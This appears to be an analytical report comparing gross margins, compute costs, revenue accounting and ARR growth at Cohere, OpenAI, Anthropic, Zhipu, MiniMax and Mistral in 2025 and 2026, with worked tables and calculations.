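Advertising has weakened the case for treating the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense. OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in early 2026, and by August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Sacra. When an ad appears beside a free user's conversation, the computing behind that conversation helps deliver what the advertiser paid for. If OpenAI has been booking this computing under sales and marketing, it may have to move some of it into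 cost of revenue, which would lower its gross margin without any change in spending.

### A fairer comparison with Cohere

Cohere has little of this cost, since it has no public chatbot and gives away only limited trial use. OpenAI's company-wide margin depends heavily on how many people use ChatGPT for free and how OpenAI accounts for them. A margin on OpenAI's business customers alone would be a fairer comparison with Cohere's 70%, but none appears to be public.

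The closest measure is OpenAI's internal "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, according to a person with knowledge of the finances cited in Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. OpenAI reportedly spent $4.5 billion running models for paying users in 2025, which implies an average margin of about 66% for the year and fits these figures well.

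OpenAI's 70% equals Cohere's figure but isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI's compute margin leaves out customer support and other delivery costs. Subtracting a full 20% of revenue for Microsoft would lower OpenAI's figure to 50%, before the cost of support staff.

The compute margin also combines corporate and consumer products, as Fortune (2025) notes, and their margins could differ a lot. If each made up half of revenue, as 凤凰网 reports for the third quarter of 2026, an overall margin of 70% could mean 80% on consumers and 60% on businesses, or the reverse. Consumers who pay $20 a month and ask a few questions a week must be very profitable. Companies whose programmers run coding agents all day use far more computing, but OpenAI charges them for usage beyond what their subscriptions include.

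Even if OpenAI's margin covered only business customers, it would still differ from Cohere's overall margin because OpenAI pays for the chips that run its models, while some of Cohere's customers pay for their own. The closest comparison would be Cohere's margin on Model Vault and its pay-per-token platform, where Cohere also pays for the computing, but that margin is undisclosed.

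## What Anthropic's IPO filing shows about margin

Unlike OpenAI and Cohere, Anthropic has published its accounts. They give exact figures for revenue and computing costs, but don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training new models. After all computing costs, Anthropic kept about 42% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That figure isn't comparable with Cohere's 70% gross margin, which excludes training costs.

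### The filing and its amendments

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, usually an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The public version left the share price and the number of shares blank, and its accounts ran only to 30 June.

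Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that Anthropic couldn't prepare full third-quarter statements in the 26 days after the quarter ended than that it was hiding its results, as some commentators suspected. Anthropic did state that its third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, used that multiple to calculate revenue of about $16.9 billion, very close to the final figure.

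Anthropic added third-quarter figures to the filing in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2025 annual accounts are audited but the 2026 figures are not. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares, which would make the sale worth $58 billion to $64 billion. By 18 November the company was telling prospective investors to expect a price near the top of that range or above it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026).

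### One line for all computing

Anthropic doesn't seem to report a gross margin. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its total operating expenses for that quarter at $17.5 billion. Subtracting them from its revenue of $17.0 billion gives roughly its operating loss of $567 million, so the total already includes any cost of revenue.

Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the largest of these expenses, compute and infrastructure, at $9.863 billion for the third quarter. It cautions that this amount includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so the figure does not establish a gross margin.

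Outsiders lack the figures to separate the cost of serving customers from the rest of the cost line. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic reports neither how many tokens its models processed for customers nor what each token cost. Multiplying the two would give the cost of serving customers. They want the SEC to require both figures, much as it requires oil companies to report their production and cost per barrel.

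The accounts do allow a broader measure, the share of revenue left after all computing:

Margin after all compute = (revenue − all computing expense) ÷ revenue

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.545 billion | $4.381 billion | −72% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | about $3.39 billion | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | about $5.56 billion | 52% |
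| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | 42% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.242 billion | $18.808 billion | 43% |

The computing figures for the first two quarters are calculated from two reported numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year total, and Strauss and O'Reilly report that computing cost 64% more in the second quarter than in the first. The results agree with Sacra, which puts second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times computing expense.

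In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. Computing expense rose 382% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it was about $2.05 billion in the earlier quarter. Revenue in that quarter was $1.38 billion, which makes the margin about −48%. The margin improved by 90 percentage points over the following year because revenue grew much faster than computing expense.

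The margin after all compute costs is harder for a company to inflate than gross margin. OpenAI can raise its gross margin by booking the cost of computing for free users under marketing or research, but that wouldn't change its margin after all compute costs.

### Why the margin fell in the third quarter

The margin fell by ten percentage points between the second quarter and the third because computing expense rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations and to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. It said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts.

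Short-term computing was therefore about half of the compute line. The wording that Rijo quotes does not say how much more it cost, but a few assumptions show how much the difference could matter:

| Extra cost of short-term computing | The same computing at long-term prices | Third-quarter margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 billion | 42% |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | 48% |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | 52% |
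| 100% | $2.5 billion | 57% |

If short-term computing cost about 50% more, that alone would explain the whole fall in margin from the second quarter. The true effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic may have bought some short-term computing in the second quarter too. Lower prices for customers also reduced margin by about two points, based on Anthropic's estimate that they cut revenue by about $600 million.

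The second quarter's 52% may have been unusually high. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs for the next few months are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats. Revenue jumped 144% in the second quarter, and Anthropic served much of the new demand with capacity it had already arranged. When that capacity ran short, it had to pay more for extra computing at short notice. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025.

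A temporary discount also helped. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which charged a reduced rate until the full price of $1.25 billion a month took effect in July, according to *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note (Rolfes, 2026). At the full price, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter. Some of this may be for the short-term computing that Anthropic blamed, since either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, but Anthropic didn't name suppliers in its explanation.

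Anthropic expects to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity over time, which would raise its margin. The margin could rise further, without any savings, because Anthropic is changing how it obtains computing. Until recently, it mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that it accounts for these leases more like investments in equipment. Under American accounting rules, a company with this kind of lease usually spreads the cost of the equipment over its life and records the interest separately, below operating profit.

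Suppose Anthropic pays $100 for computing over five years. If it buys cloud services, the full $100 counts as computing expense. If it leases the equipment and $15 of the payments is interest, only $85 counts. Its margin after all compute is higher with the lease, even though it pays the same amount. Margins in later years may therefore not be directly comparable with those of 2026.

### Estimating gross margin from the compute line

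Anthropic's gross margin depends on how much of its computing serves customers. Training is a cost of developing future products and does not belong in cost of revenue, so excluding it raises the margin. Cost of revenue should also include customer support and payments to companies that resell Claude, which lower the margin if Anthropic records them outside the compute line.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through resellers, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays them. If they kept 20% of the price on 40% of its revenue, they would take 8% of total revenue, or about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The table below uses that assumption and leaves out support, whose cost is unknown.

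| Share of computing that serves customers | Cost in the third quarter | Margin before resellers' share | Margin after resellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.9 billion | 42% | 34% |
| 75% | $7.4 billion | 56% | 48% |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | 71% | 63% |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | 85% | 77% |

The first row is unrealistic because it assumes that Anthropic did no training. Anthropic's gross margin was therefore above 42% before deducting reseller payments and support costs. It would match Cohere's 70% if about 52% of Anthropic's computing served customers, or about 38% after deducting the assumed reseller payments. Either share is plausible for a company that develops new models as intensively as Anthropic does.

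*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo in The Information, gives a much higher figure in its title. The title does not define the margin, which could apply to a single model or one kind of sale. If it applied to the whole company, only about 25% of Anthropic's computing spending would have gone to serving customers, even before counting support and reseller costs. That is possible, but it would leave more than $7 billion of computing spending in one quarter for training, research and other uses.

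A 70% margin would be harder for Anthropic to achieve than for Cohere, because many of Cohere's customers supply their own chips. Anthropic would have to charge more than three times what it spends on chips.

### Gross and net booking of cloud sales

When Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic can count as revenue either the customer's full payment (gross booking) or only the part that Amazon passes on (net booking). Under accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls it is the "principal" and books the full price, while an "agent" that arranges the sale books only its own share.

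Cape Fear Advisors found in the October filing that Anthropic books these sales gross, a practice Rolfes had described in June. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group had expected the SEC and large investors to examine the choice closely because it affects how big Anthropic appears.

It also affects margin. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for using Claude. Amazon keeps $20 and passes $80 to Anthropic, which spends $35 on the computing. Anthropic could present the sale in three ways:

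| | Gross, with Amazon's share in cost of revenue | Gross, with Amazon's share in sales and marketing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of revenue | $55 | $35 | $35 |
| Gross profit | $45 | $65 | $45 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Left after computing and Amazon's share | $45 | $45 | $45 |

Anthropic has $45 left in every case, but its gross margin ranges from 45% to 65%. Revenue is always highest when Anthropic books the sale gross. Its margin is then the lowest if it counts Amazon's $20 as a cost of revenue and the highest if it counts the $20 as a selling expense. An investor therefore needs to know whether Anthropic books the sale gross or net and how it classifies the platform's share.

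The margin after all compute has the same weakness. If Anthropic records the platforms' share outside the compute line, its third-quarter revenue includes money that the platforms kept, but its computing expense does not. If they kept 8% of revenue, as assumed earlier, net booking would reduce revenue from $17.0 billion to $15.6 billion and the margin from 42% to 37%. If the compute line already includes their share, net booking would raise the margin to 45%.

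OpenAI appears to use net booking when Microsoft resells its models, meaning it counts only its share of the sales as revenue. This assumes that the revenue it recorded from those sales in 2025 was the $303 million Microsoft paid it.

If both companies made the $100 sale in the example on the same terms, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI $80. After the same $35 in computing costs, each would have earned $45, but Anthropic's gross margin would be 65% and OpenAI's 56% because of the difference in accounting. Cohere's 70% margin is similarly uncertain because it also sells through cloud platforms.

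### How earlier estimates compare

Before the filing, the usual figure for Anthropic's 2025 gross margin was about 40%, which seems to have been Anthropic's own projection. An anonymous web page, *Private Company Research Note*, lists it alongside $4.1 billion of training costs for 2025 and attributes both to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal or The Information. The page is a weak source, but readers can check its figures against the published accounts.

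The leaked figures fit Anthropic's accounts well, though the test is rough because delivery costs include more than computing. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, so a 40% gross margin implies delivery costs of about $2.75 billion. Adding $4.1 billion for training gives $6.85 billion for the year. Anthropic reported $4.38 billion of computing costs for the first nine months, which leaves $2.47 billion for the fourth quarter. That is about what we would expect from steady growth between the third quarter, at $2.05 billion, and the first quarter of 2026, at $3.39 billion.

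A company's gross margin can be far higher than its margin after all compute. With a gross margin of 40% in 2025, Anthropic would have had a margin after all compute of about −49%, because its spending on training was almost as large as its revenue.

Anthropic's gross margin has probably risen since then. If it had still been 40% in the third quarter of 2026, delivering Anthropic's services would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the company spent on all its computing, including training. Delivery costs could have been that high only if they included large expenses not counted as computing, such as payments to resellers, and training made up very little of the computing spending.

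Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 29% for the first quarter of 2026 and 44% for the second. He subtracted reported computing costs per dollar of revenue, which were 71 cents in the first quarter and a projected 56 cents in the second, and counted the rest as gross profit. Anthropic's accounts show that all computing cost about 72 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, so his 71 cents must have included training. His result is therefore a margin after all computing costs, not a gross margin.

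Even on that basis, the second-quarter margin estimate was too low. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, so the margin was 52%. Rolfes had treated the third quarter as the real test because the SpaceX discount would be over. He wrote that if the ratio worsened, the second quarter's improvement would have been an accident of timing. Computing costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, still far below the first-quarter level, so timing seems to explain part of the improvement but not most of it.

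Rolfes also suggested that Anthropic might earn margins of only 15% to 25% on customers who use its models heavily through its programming interface, and more than 60% on light subscribers. Given the accounts, the lower range is hard to believe as an average for usage-based sales, which provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those sales had earned 25% and subscriptions had cost nothing to serve, the overall gross margin would have been about 41%. Yet Anthropic kept 43% of its revenue even after paying for all its computing, including training. Margins on some very large customers with discounts may still be as low as Rolfes suggested, but margins on other usage-based customers must then be much higher.

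## Margins at Mistral, Zhipu and other model developers

Smaller developers offer a better test than OpenAI and Anthropic of how much of Cohere's 70% gross margin comes from customers supplying their own chips, because the two larger companies differ from Cohere in too many other ways. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Zhipu reports separate margins for private and hosted sales. Mistral, a French developer whose business resembles Cohere's, is still private, and its gross margin doesn't appear to be public.

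### Zhipu's private and hosted sales

Zhipu is a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and has since renamed itself Z.AI. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million), not far below the estimates for Cohere.

Zhipu divides its sales into on-premise and cloud-based deployment. In on-premise deployment, the model runs on the customer's own servers or private cloud, as in Cohere's private deployments. In cloud-based deployment, Zhipu pays for the computing and charges by usage or subscription. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives the 2024 and full-year 2025 figures below, and Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives those for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures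 minus those for the first half.

| Period | On-premise share of revenue | On-premise gross margin | Cloud gross margin | Company gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95.5% | 53.6% | 76.1% | 54.6% |
| 2023 | 90.4% | 68.2% | 31.0% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | 84.5% | 66.0% | 3.3% | 56.3% |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 48.8% | 18.9% | 41.0% |
| First half of 2025 | 84.8% | 59.1% | −0.4% | 50.0% |
| Second half of 2025 | 69.8% | 44.4% | 22.4% | 37.7% |
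| First half of 2026 | 13.5% | 37.9% | 24.6% | 26.4% |

On-premise sales have earned a higher margin than cloud sales in every period since 2023. Cloud sales had the higher margin in 2022, but that means little because they came to only 2.6 million yuan that year.

Zhipu's two margins are better evidence about how delivery affects margin than any comparison between Cohere and OpenAI, because Zhipu sells the same family of models both ways, under the same management and accounting policies. If it left some delivery costs out of cost of revenue, both margins would probably look too high, but the gap between them might still be about right. A difference between two companies' reported margins could come entirely from how they classify costs.

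The gap between Zhipu's on-premise and cloud margins has shrunk quickly, though, from 59 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 22 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2026. Zhipu attributes the fall in its overall margin mainly to the shift towards cloud sales, but the size of that effect depends heavily on which period's margins are used to measure it. At the margins of early 2025, when Zhipu sold cloud service at cost, a drop in the on-premise share of revenue from 85% to 13.5% would have cut the overall margin from 50% to about 8%. At the margins of early 2026, when the cloud business earned a margin of its own, the same shift would have cut it from 36% to 26%.

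### The same mix as Cohere, but a lower margin

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu made 84.8% of its revenue from on-premise sales. Cohere's reported share from private deployments in May 2025 was roughly 85%. The two companies seem to have had almost the same mix of sales, yet Zhipu's gross margin was 50% and Cohere's averaged about 70% over the year.

Most of that 20-point difference comes from margins on private sales, where Zhipu earned 59% and Cohere reportedly up to 80%, rather than from delivery mix. Cohere may charge more, need fewer engineers for each installation, or count fewer of those engineers as a delivery cost. Zhipu's cost of revenue includes the wages of staff who install and maintain its systems, along with a provision for warranty repairs. Cohere's practice is unknown, so some of the difference could come from accounting.

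Zhipu's on-premise work also involves a lot of custom engineering. Bansal (2026), in an analysis for S&P Global, describes it as installing bespoke systems in clients' data centres. The on-premise margin fell from 66.0% in 2024 to 48.8% in 2025, which Knowledge Atlas Technology attributed mainly to putting more delivery resources into meeting customers' needs.

The margin fell again in 2026, to 37.9%. On-premise revenue fell 20% from a year earlier, while the cost of on-premise delivery rose 21%. Zhipu's margin on agent systems for companies fell from 64.6% to 35.6% as customers asked for more varied uses, and Z.AI reported significant development and delivery costs for them. Its margin on general-purpose models also fell, from 58.5% to 42.3%, partly because delivery and maintenance costs did not fall with sales.

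In about 18 months, the margin on one type of delivery fell by 28 points, more than twice the remaining gap between Zhipu's two types. Cohere faces the same risk as it expands sales of North, its agent platform.

### What the comparison inside Zhipu leaves uncontrolled

Zhipu's cloud and on-premise businesses have different customers. Public-sector clients prefer on-premise delivery, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, and Zhipu has courted state-dominated industries such as telecommunications. If those buyers pay more for the same software, some of the on-premise margin is due to the type of customer. The products also differ, since coding subscriptions belong to the cloud business and most custom agent systems to the on-premise one.

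Price competition in China has probably hurt cloud services more than installed systems, because customers can switch between hosted models far more easily. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted a company representative who said Zhipu's price was one-seventh of its rivals' and expected American developers to end up sacrificing profit to compete as well. Zhipu's cloud margin of −0.4% in early 2025 may therefore be due more to low prices in China than to the cost of hosting.

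Later events support that reading. In February 2026 Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%, and by March its usage prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. It had more demand than it had the computing capacity to serve. Zhipu described the market as moving away from a "blind price war".

Zhipu's claims about its costs are harder to square with its margin. By late August 2026 its average usage price had risen about 101% since the start of the year, and it reported that the cost of processing a token had fallen 80%. Together, those changes would turn the 22.4% cloud margin of late 2025 into one above 90%:

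1 − (77.6 × 0.2) ÷ (100 × 2.01) = 92%

The actual margin for the first half was 24.6%. Some of the price rises and savings must have come too late to affect it much, or applied to only part of the business. Zhipu may also have been paying for idle chips. If the savings are as broad as the company implies, its cloud margin should be much higher in the second half of 2026, and could overtake the on-premise margin.

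Timing also complicates the comparison. Zhipu books an on-premise sale when the customer accepts the system, but books cloud revenue as it provides the service, so a few large installations can change the on-premise margin in a given half-year, especially now that on-premise sales are small.

### MiniMax and the cost of a consumer business

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, makes models for text, video and speech. Its best-known consumer products are Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and Hailuo AI, a video generator. Consumer products brought in $53.1 million of its $79 million of revenue in 2025, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million*. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts gross profit at $20.1 million, which makes the gross margin 25.4%.

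In its listing documents, MiniMax split the margin by business for the first nine months of 2025:

| Business | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | $38.0 million | $36.2 million | 4.7% |
| Developer platform and enterprise services | $15.4 million | $4.7 million | 69.4% |
| Total | $53.4 million | $41.0 million | 23.3% |

MiniMax's consumer products averaged about 27.6 million monthly users, but only 1.8 million people paid. MiniMax appears to include the computing for all users in cost of sales, whereas OpenAI probably books some of its free users' computing elsewhere. Serving each user cost MiniMax only about 15 cents a month, but this used up nearly all of its consumer revenue, 29% of which came from advertising.

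MiniMax's 69.4% margin on enterprise sales suggests that a developer can reach about 70% without running its models on customers' chips. Most of these sales are to customers who send requests to MiniMax's platform and pay by the token. The rest include some models licensed for customers' own systems and some computing reserved for individual customers, and MiniMax doesn't report their margins separately. Licences could account for part of the high margin, but the enterprise margin was already at least 63% in both 2023 and 2024.

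The improvement in MiniMax's margin doesn't seem to have lasted. In the first half of 2026, enterprise and platform sales grew to $73.9 million, or 63.4% of revenue, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). If each business had kept its 2025 margin, this shift towards the higher-margin business should have raised the company's margin to about 46%, but the actual figure was 17.9%. MiniMax presented this as an improvement on 12.1% a year earlier, but its accounts imply a margin of about 34% for the second half of 2025, so the margin had roughly halved in six months.

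MiniMax did not break down the 2026 margin in its announcement. If the margin on consumer products was still 4.7%, the enterprise margin was about 25%, almost the same as Zhipu's cloud margin. If the enterprise margin had stayed at 69.4%, consumer products would have lost 72 cents on every dollar of revenue, which is hard to believe after a small profit the year before. More likely, the new enterprise revenue was much less profitable than the old. Much of the growth came from rising usage and from the Token Plan, a subscription that customers adopted rapidly.

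MiniMax's consumer business explains its low margin in 2025 but probably not in 2026. Cohere has no consumer business, which helps its margin. But MiniMax's experience suggests that a 70% margin on a small hosted business can disappear when the business grows about eightfold in a year. Cohere faces this risk with Model Vault, where it pays for the chips.

### Mistral and the cost of owning data centres

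Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, sells models that companies and governments can run on their own hardware. It also runs a hosted service and a chatbot for the public. Mistral has not published how its sales divide among these products, so Cohere's and Zhipu's margins are not a sound basis for estimating its own.

In 2025 Mistral also announced a service that supplies computing to customers, Mistral Compute, and it has been building data-centre capacity for it. Cohere told investors that it avoids this kind of spending. Owning a data centre makes most of the cost of computing fixed, whether or not customers use the chips.

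Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from licences at an 80% gross margin. It then spends $100 million on a data centre that lasts five years, which adds $20 million a year to its costs. Electricity and staff add another $5 million a year. At full use, the data centre brings in $60 million a year.

| | Licences only | With a half-used data centre | With a fully used data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
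| Revenue | $50 million | $80 million | $110 million |
| Cost of revenue | $10 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Gross profit | $40 million | $45 million | $75 million |
| Gross margin | 80% | 56% | 68% |

The data centre lowers gross margin even when customers use all of it, although gross profit then almost doubles. It adds to gross profit only if customers use more than about 42% of it. The developer also needs $100 million before the first customer pays. If it borrows the money, gross margin normally excludes the interest.

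If Mistral's gross margin is lower than Cohere's, the reason might be that Mistral sells more computing along with its models, rather than that the models are less profitable.

### The margins side by side

The table below gives the main figures for all six developers. "Leaked" covers figures that became public through the press or unauthorised disclosure, including those in Cohere's memo.

| Developer | Period | Revenue measure | Margin | Definition used | Status |
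|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2025 | ARR of about $240 million at year-end | About 70% | Gross margin, costs not defined | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Recognised revenue of $13.07 billion | 43% | Gross margin, costs not defined | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Recognised revenue of $13.07 billion | 33% | Adjusted gross margin, adjustments not disclosed | Leaked |
| OpenAI | August to December 2025 | Estimated revenue of $6.1 billion | About 30% | Gross margin before Microsoft's share | Estimated |
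| OpenAI | October 2025 | | 70% | Revenue minus cost of running models for paying users | Leaked |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Recognised revenue of $4.585 billion | About 40% | Gross margin, costs not defined | Projection, leaked |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue of $16.96 billion | 42% | Margin after all compute | Filed, unaudited |
| Zhipu | 2025 | Recognised revenue of 724 million yuan | 41.0% | Gross margin | Filed, audited |
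| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | Recognised revenue of 954 million yuan | 26.4% | Gross margin | Filed, unaudited |
| MiniMax | 2025 | Recognised revenue of $79.0 million | 25.4% | Gross margin, training excluded | Filed, audited |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | Recognised revenue of $116.6 million | 17.9% | Gross margin, training excluded | Filed, unaudited |
| Mistral | | | | | |

Cohere's gross margin is the only company-wide figure near 70%, and it has the least public detail behind it. OpenAI's 70% excludes the cost of free users and support staff. The closest company-wide figure in any published accounts is Zhipu's 64.6% for 2023, when on-premise sales made up 90% of its revenue. That makes Cohere's figure believable for a company that sells mostly private deployments, but Zhipu's margin fell the following year.

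## Growth rates at Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic

Cohere claimed in a February 2026 memo that it grew by more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025. Public ARR figures imply about 40%, and growth seems to have slowed to roughly 20% a quarter in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far larger, each grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

### Cohere's ARR since 2024

Most figures for Cohere's ARR are outside estimates. The growth rates below assume that a figure given for a month refers to the middle of that month.

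| Date | ARR | Who gave the figure | Growth per quarter since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $22 million | Sacra, estimate | |
| End of 2024 | $62 million | Sacra, estimate | 39% |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Reuters, as annualised revenue | 38% |
| October 2025 | $150 million | Sacra, estimate | 28% |
| End of 2025 | $240 million | Cohere's memo, seen by CNBC | 76% |

The last rate is the least certain because it covers a short period. ARR grew at a rate of 60% a quarter if the October estimate was for the first day of the month, and about 100% a quarter if it was for the last day.

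Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi, in *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*, put Cohere's annualised revenue at $70 million at the start of 2025, more than three times its level in March 2024. This is higher than Sacra's $62 million, but the two figures need not conflict. A company growing 40% a quarter grows about 12% a month, so $62 million at the end of December would have become $69 million by the end of January.

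### Testing the claim of 50% a quarter

Four quarters of 50% growth would have multiplied Cohere's ARR by 5.06 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The rise from $62 million to $240 million was only 3.9 times, which means a steady rate of:

(240 ÷ 62)^(1/4) − 1 = 40% a quarter

Starting from $70 million, the rate is 36%.

Sacra's starting estimate could be too high. The memo's claim holds only if ARR at the end of 2024 was $47 million or less, which the $70 million reported by Victor and colleagues makes less likely. However, Reuters reported in a May 2025 headline that annualised revenue had doubled to $100 million, which suggests a lower figure. If Cohere counted that doubling from the start of the year, it began 2025 at about $50 million and grew 48% a quarter, close to the memo's claim. If it counted from a year earlier, the headline doesn't show what ARR was in December 2024.

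Cohere might also have averaged four uneven quarterly growth rates. A simple average of uneven rates is always higher than the steady rate that gives the same total growth, but here the difference is tiny. Quarter-end figures estimated from the table give growth of about 38%, 32%, 28% and 67%, which averages 41%. To average 50% with the same total growth, Cohere would have needed something like three quarters at 15% and one at 155%. No order of those quarters fits both $100 million in May and $150 million in October.

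The 50% more likely refers to something other than total ARR. Hemmadi describes it as growth in sales, which could mean recognised revenue or new contracts. Recognised revenue fits poorly if Cohere books it evenly over each contract, because the ARR figures would then imply quarterly revenue growth of about 38%, 35%, 30% and 50%. Recognised revenue could fit if Cohere books much of each licence fee on delivery.

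New contracts fit better. Suppose the ARR that Cohere added in each quarter was 50% more than it had added in the quarter before:

| Quarter of 2025 | ARR added | ARR at the end of the quarter | Growth in total ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $22 million | $84 million | 35% |
| Second | $33 million | $117 million | 39% |
| Third | $49 million | $166 million | 42% |
| Fourth | $74 million | $240 million | 44% |

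On this path, ARR reaches $99 million in mid-May, almost exactly the figure Reuters reported. In October the path is above Sacra's figure of $150 million, but that was an estimate. Cohere could truthfully have claimed 50% growth in new sales while its total ARR grew about 40% a quarter, but the four available numbers are too few to prove that it measured growth this way.

### Cohere's growth in 2026

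Cohere's next figure was for the year to the end of September 2026. Dina reports that Cohere said its ARR had grown by more than 165%, to more than 2.65 times its level a year earlier. Cohere doesn't appear to have published that earlier level, but Sacra's figure of $150 million would put ARR in September 2026 at about $400 million. Reaching that from $240 million three quarters earlier would take growth of about 18% a quarter.

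Other starting values give somewhat different results:

| ARR in September 2025 | ARR in September 2026 | Growth per quarter since December | ARR added in the last quarter of 2025 | Average ARR added per quarter in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | $345 million | 13% | $110 million | $35 million |
| $150 million | $398 million | 18% | $90 million | $53 million |
| $160 million | $424 million | 21% | $80 million | $61 million |
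| $170 million | $451 million | 23% | $70 million | $70 million |
| $180 million | $477 million | 26% | $60 million | $79 million |

Cohere's claims narrow the range. If total ARR grew by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2025, it was below $160 million at the end of September, and growth in 2026 has averaged at most about 21% a quarter. If only new ARR grew by 50%, the starting value was about $166 million and the rate is 22%.

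Cohere's growth must have slowed, whichever starting value is right. At 50% a quarter, ARR would have grown from $240 million to $810 million in three more quarters. That would be a rise of about 165% only if ARR had been $306 million in September 2025, which is more than the $240 million Cohere reported three months later.

Cohere's growth may have slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. If the starting value was below about $170 million, Cohere added less ARR in an average quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. This could be partly seasonal, because large organisations often sign contracts before their budget year ends. If so, the last quarter of 2026 should be strong again.

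The 165% figure makes the slowdown hard to see because it includes the last quarter of 2025, when ARR rose by 60% if it started from $150 million. That quarter will soon drop out of the comparison. If ARR grows another 18% by the end of December 2026, it will be about $470 million, up 96% from a year earlier. The fall from 165% to 96% would look like a sudden slowdown, although the quarterly growth rate had not changed.

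### Revenue from acquisitions

Some of Cohere's growth in 2026 may have come from companies it bought. In April, Cohere announced an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and to have headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto. By late November it had made four acquisitions during the year, all in Europe, according to Rieger (2026), in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*

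It is unclear whether the 165% growth includes Aleph Alpha's revenue. Sacra attributes the growth to new customers and to existing customers buying more after the launch of North, and does not mention acquisitions. But companies normally add an acquired business's contracts to their ARR once the purchase is complete, and Cohere has not published a growth rate excluding acquired contracts.

If $20 million of a $398 million total came from acquired companies, the rest of the business grew by 152% over the year and 16% a quarter since December. If $40 million did, those rates fall to 138% and 14%. Aleph Alpha had moved from building general-purpose models towards specialised applications for businesses and governments, so its contracts may include more consulting than Cohere's usually do. It is also unclear whether Cohere would count that work as recurring.

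### OpenAI and Anthropic by quarter

OpenAI and Anthropic report quarterly revenue rather than ARR. The two measures grow at the same rate when growth is steady, so comparing percentages is reasonable. Comparing the amounts requires multiplying a quarter's revenue by four.

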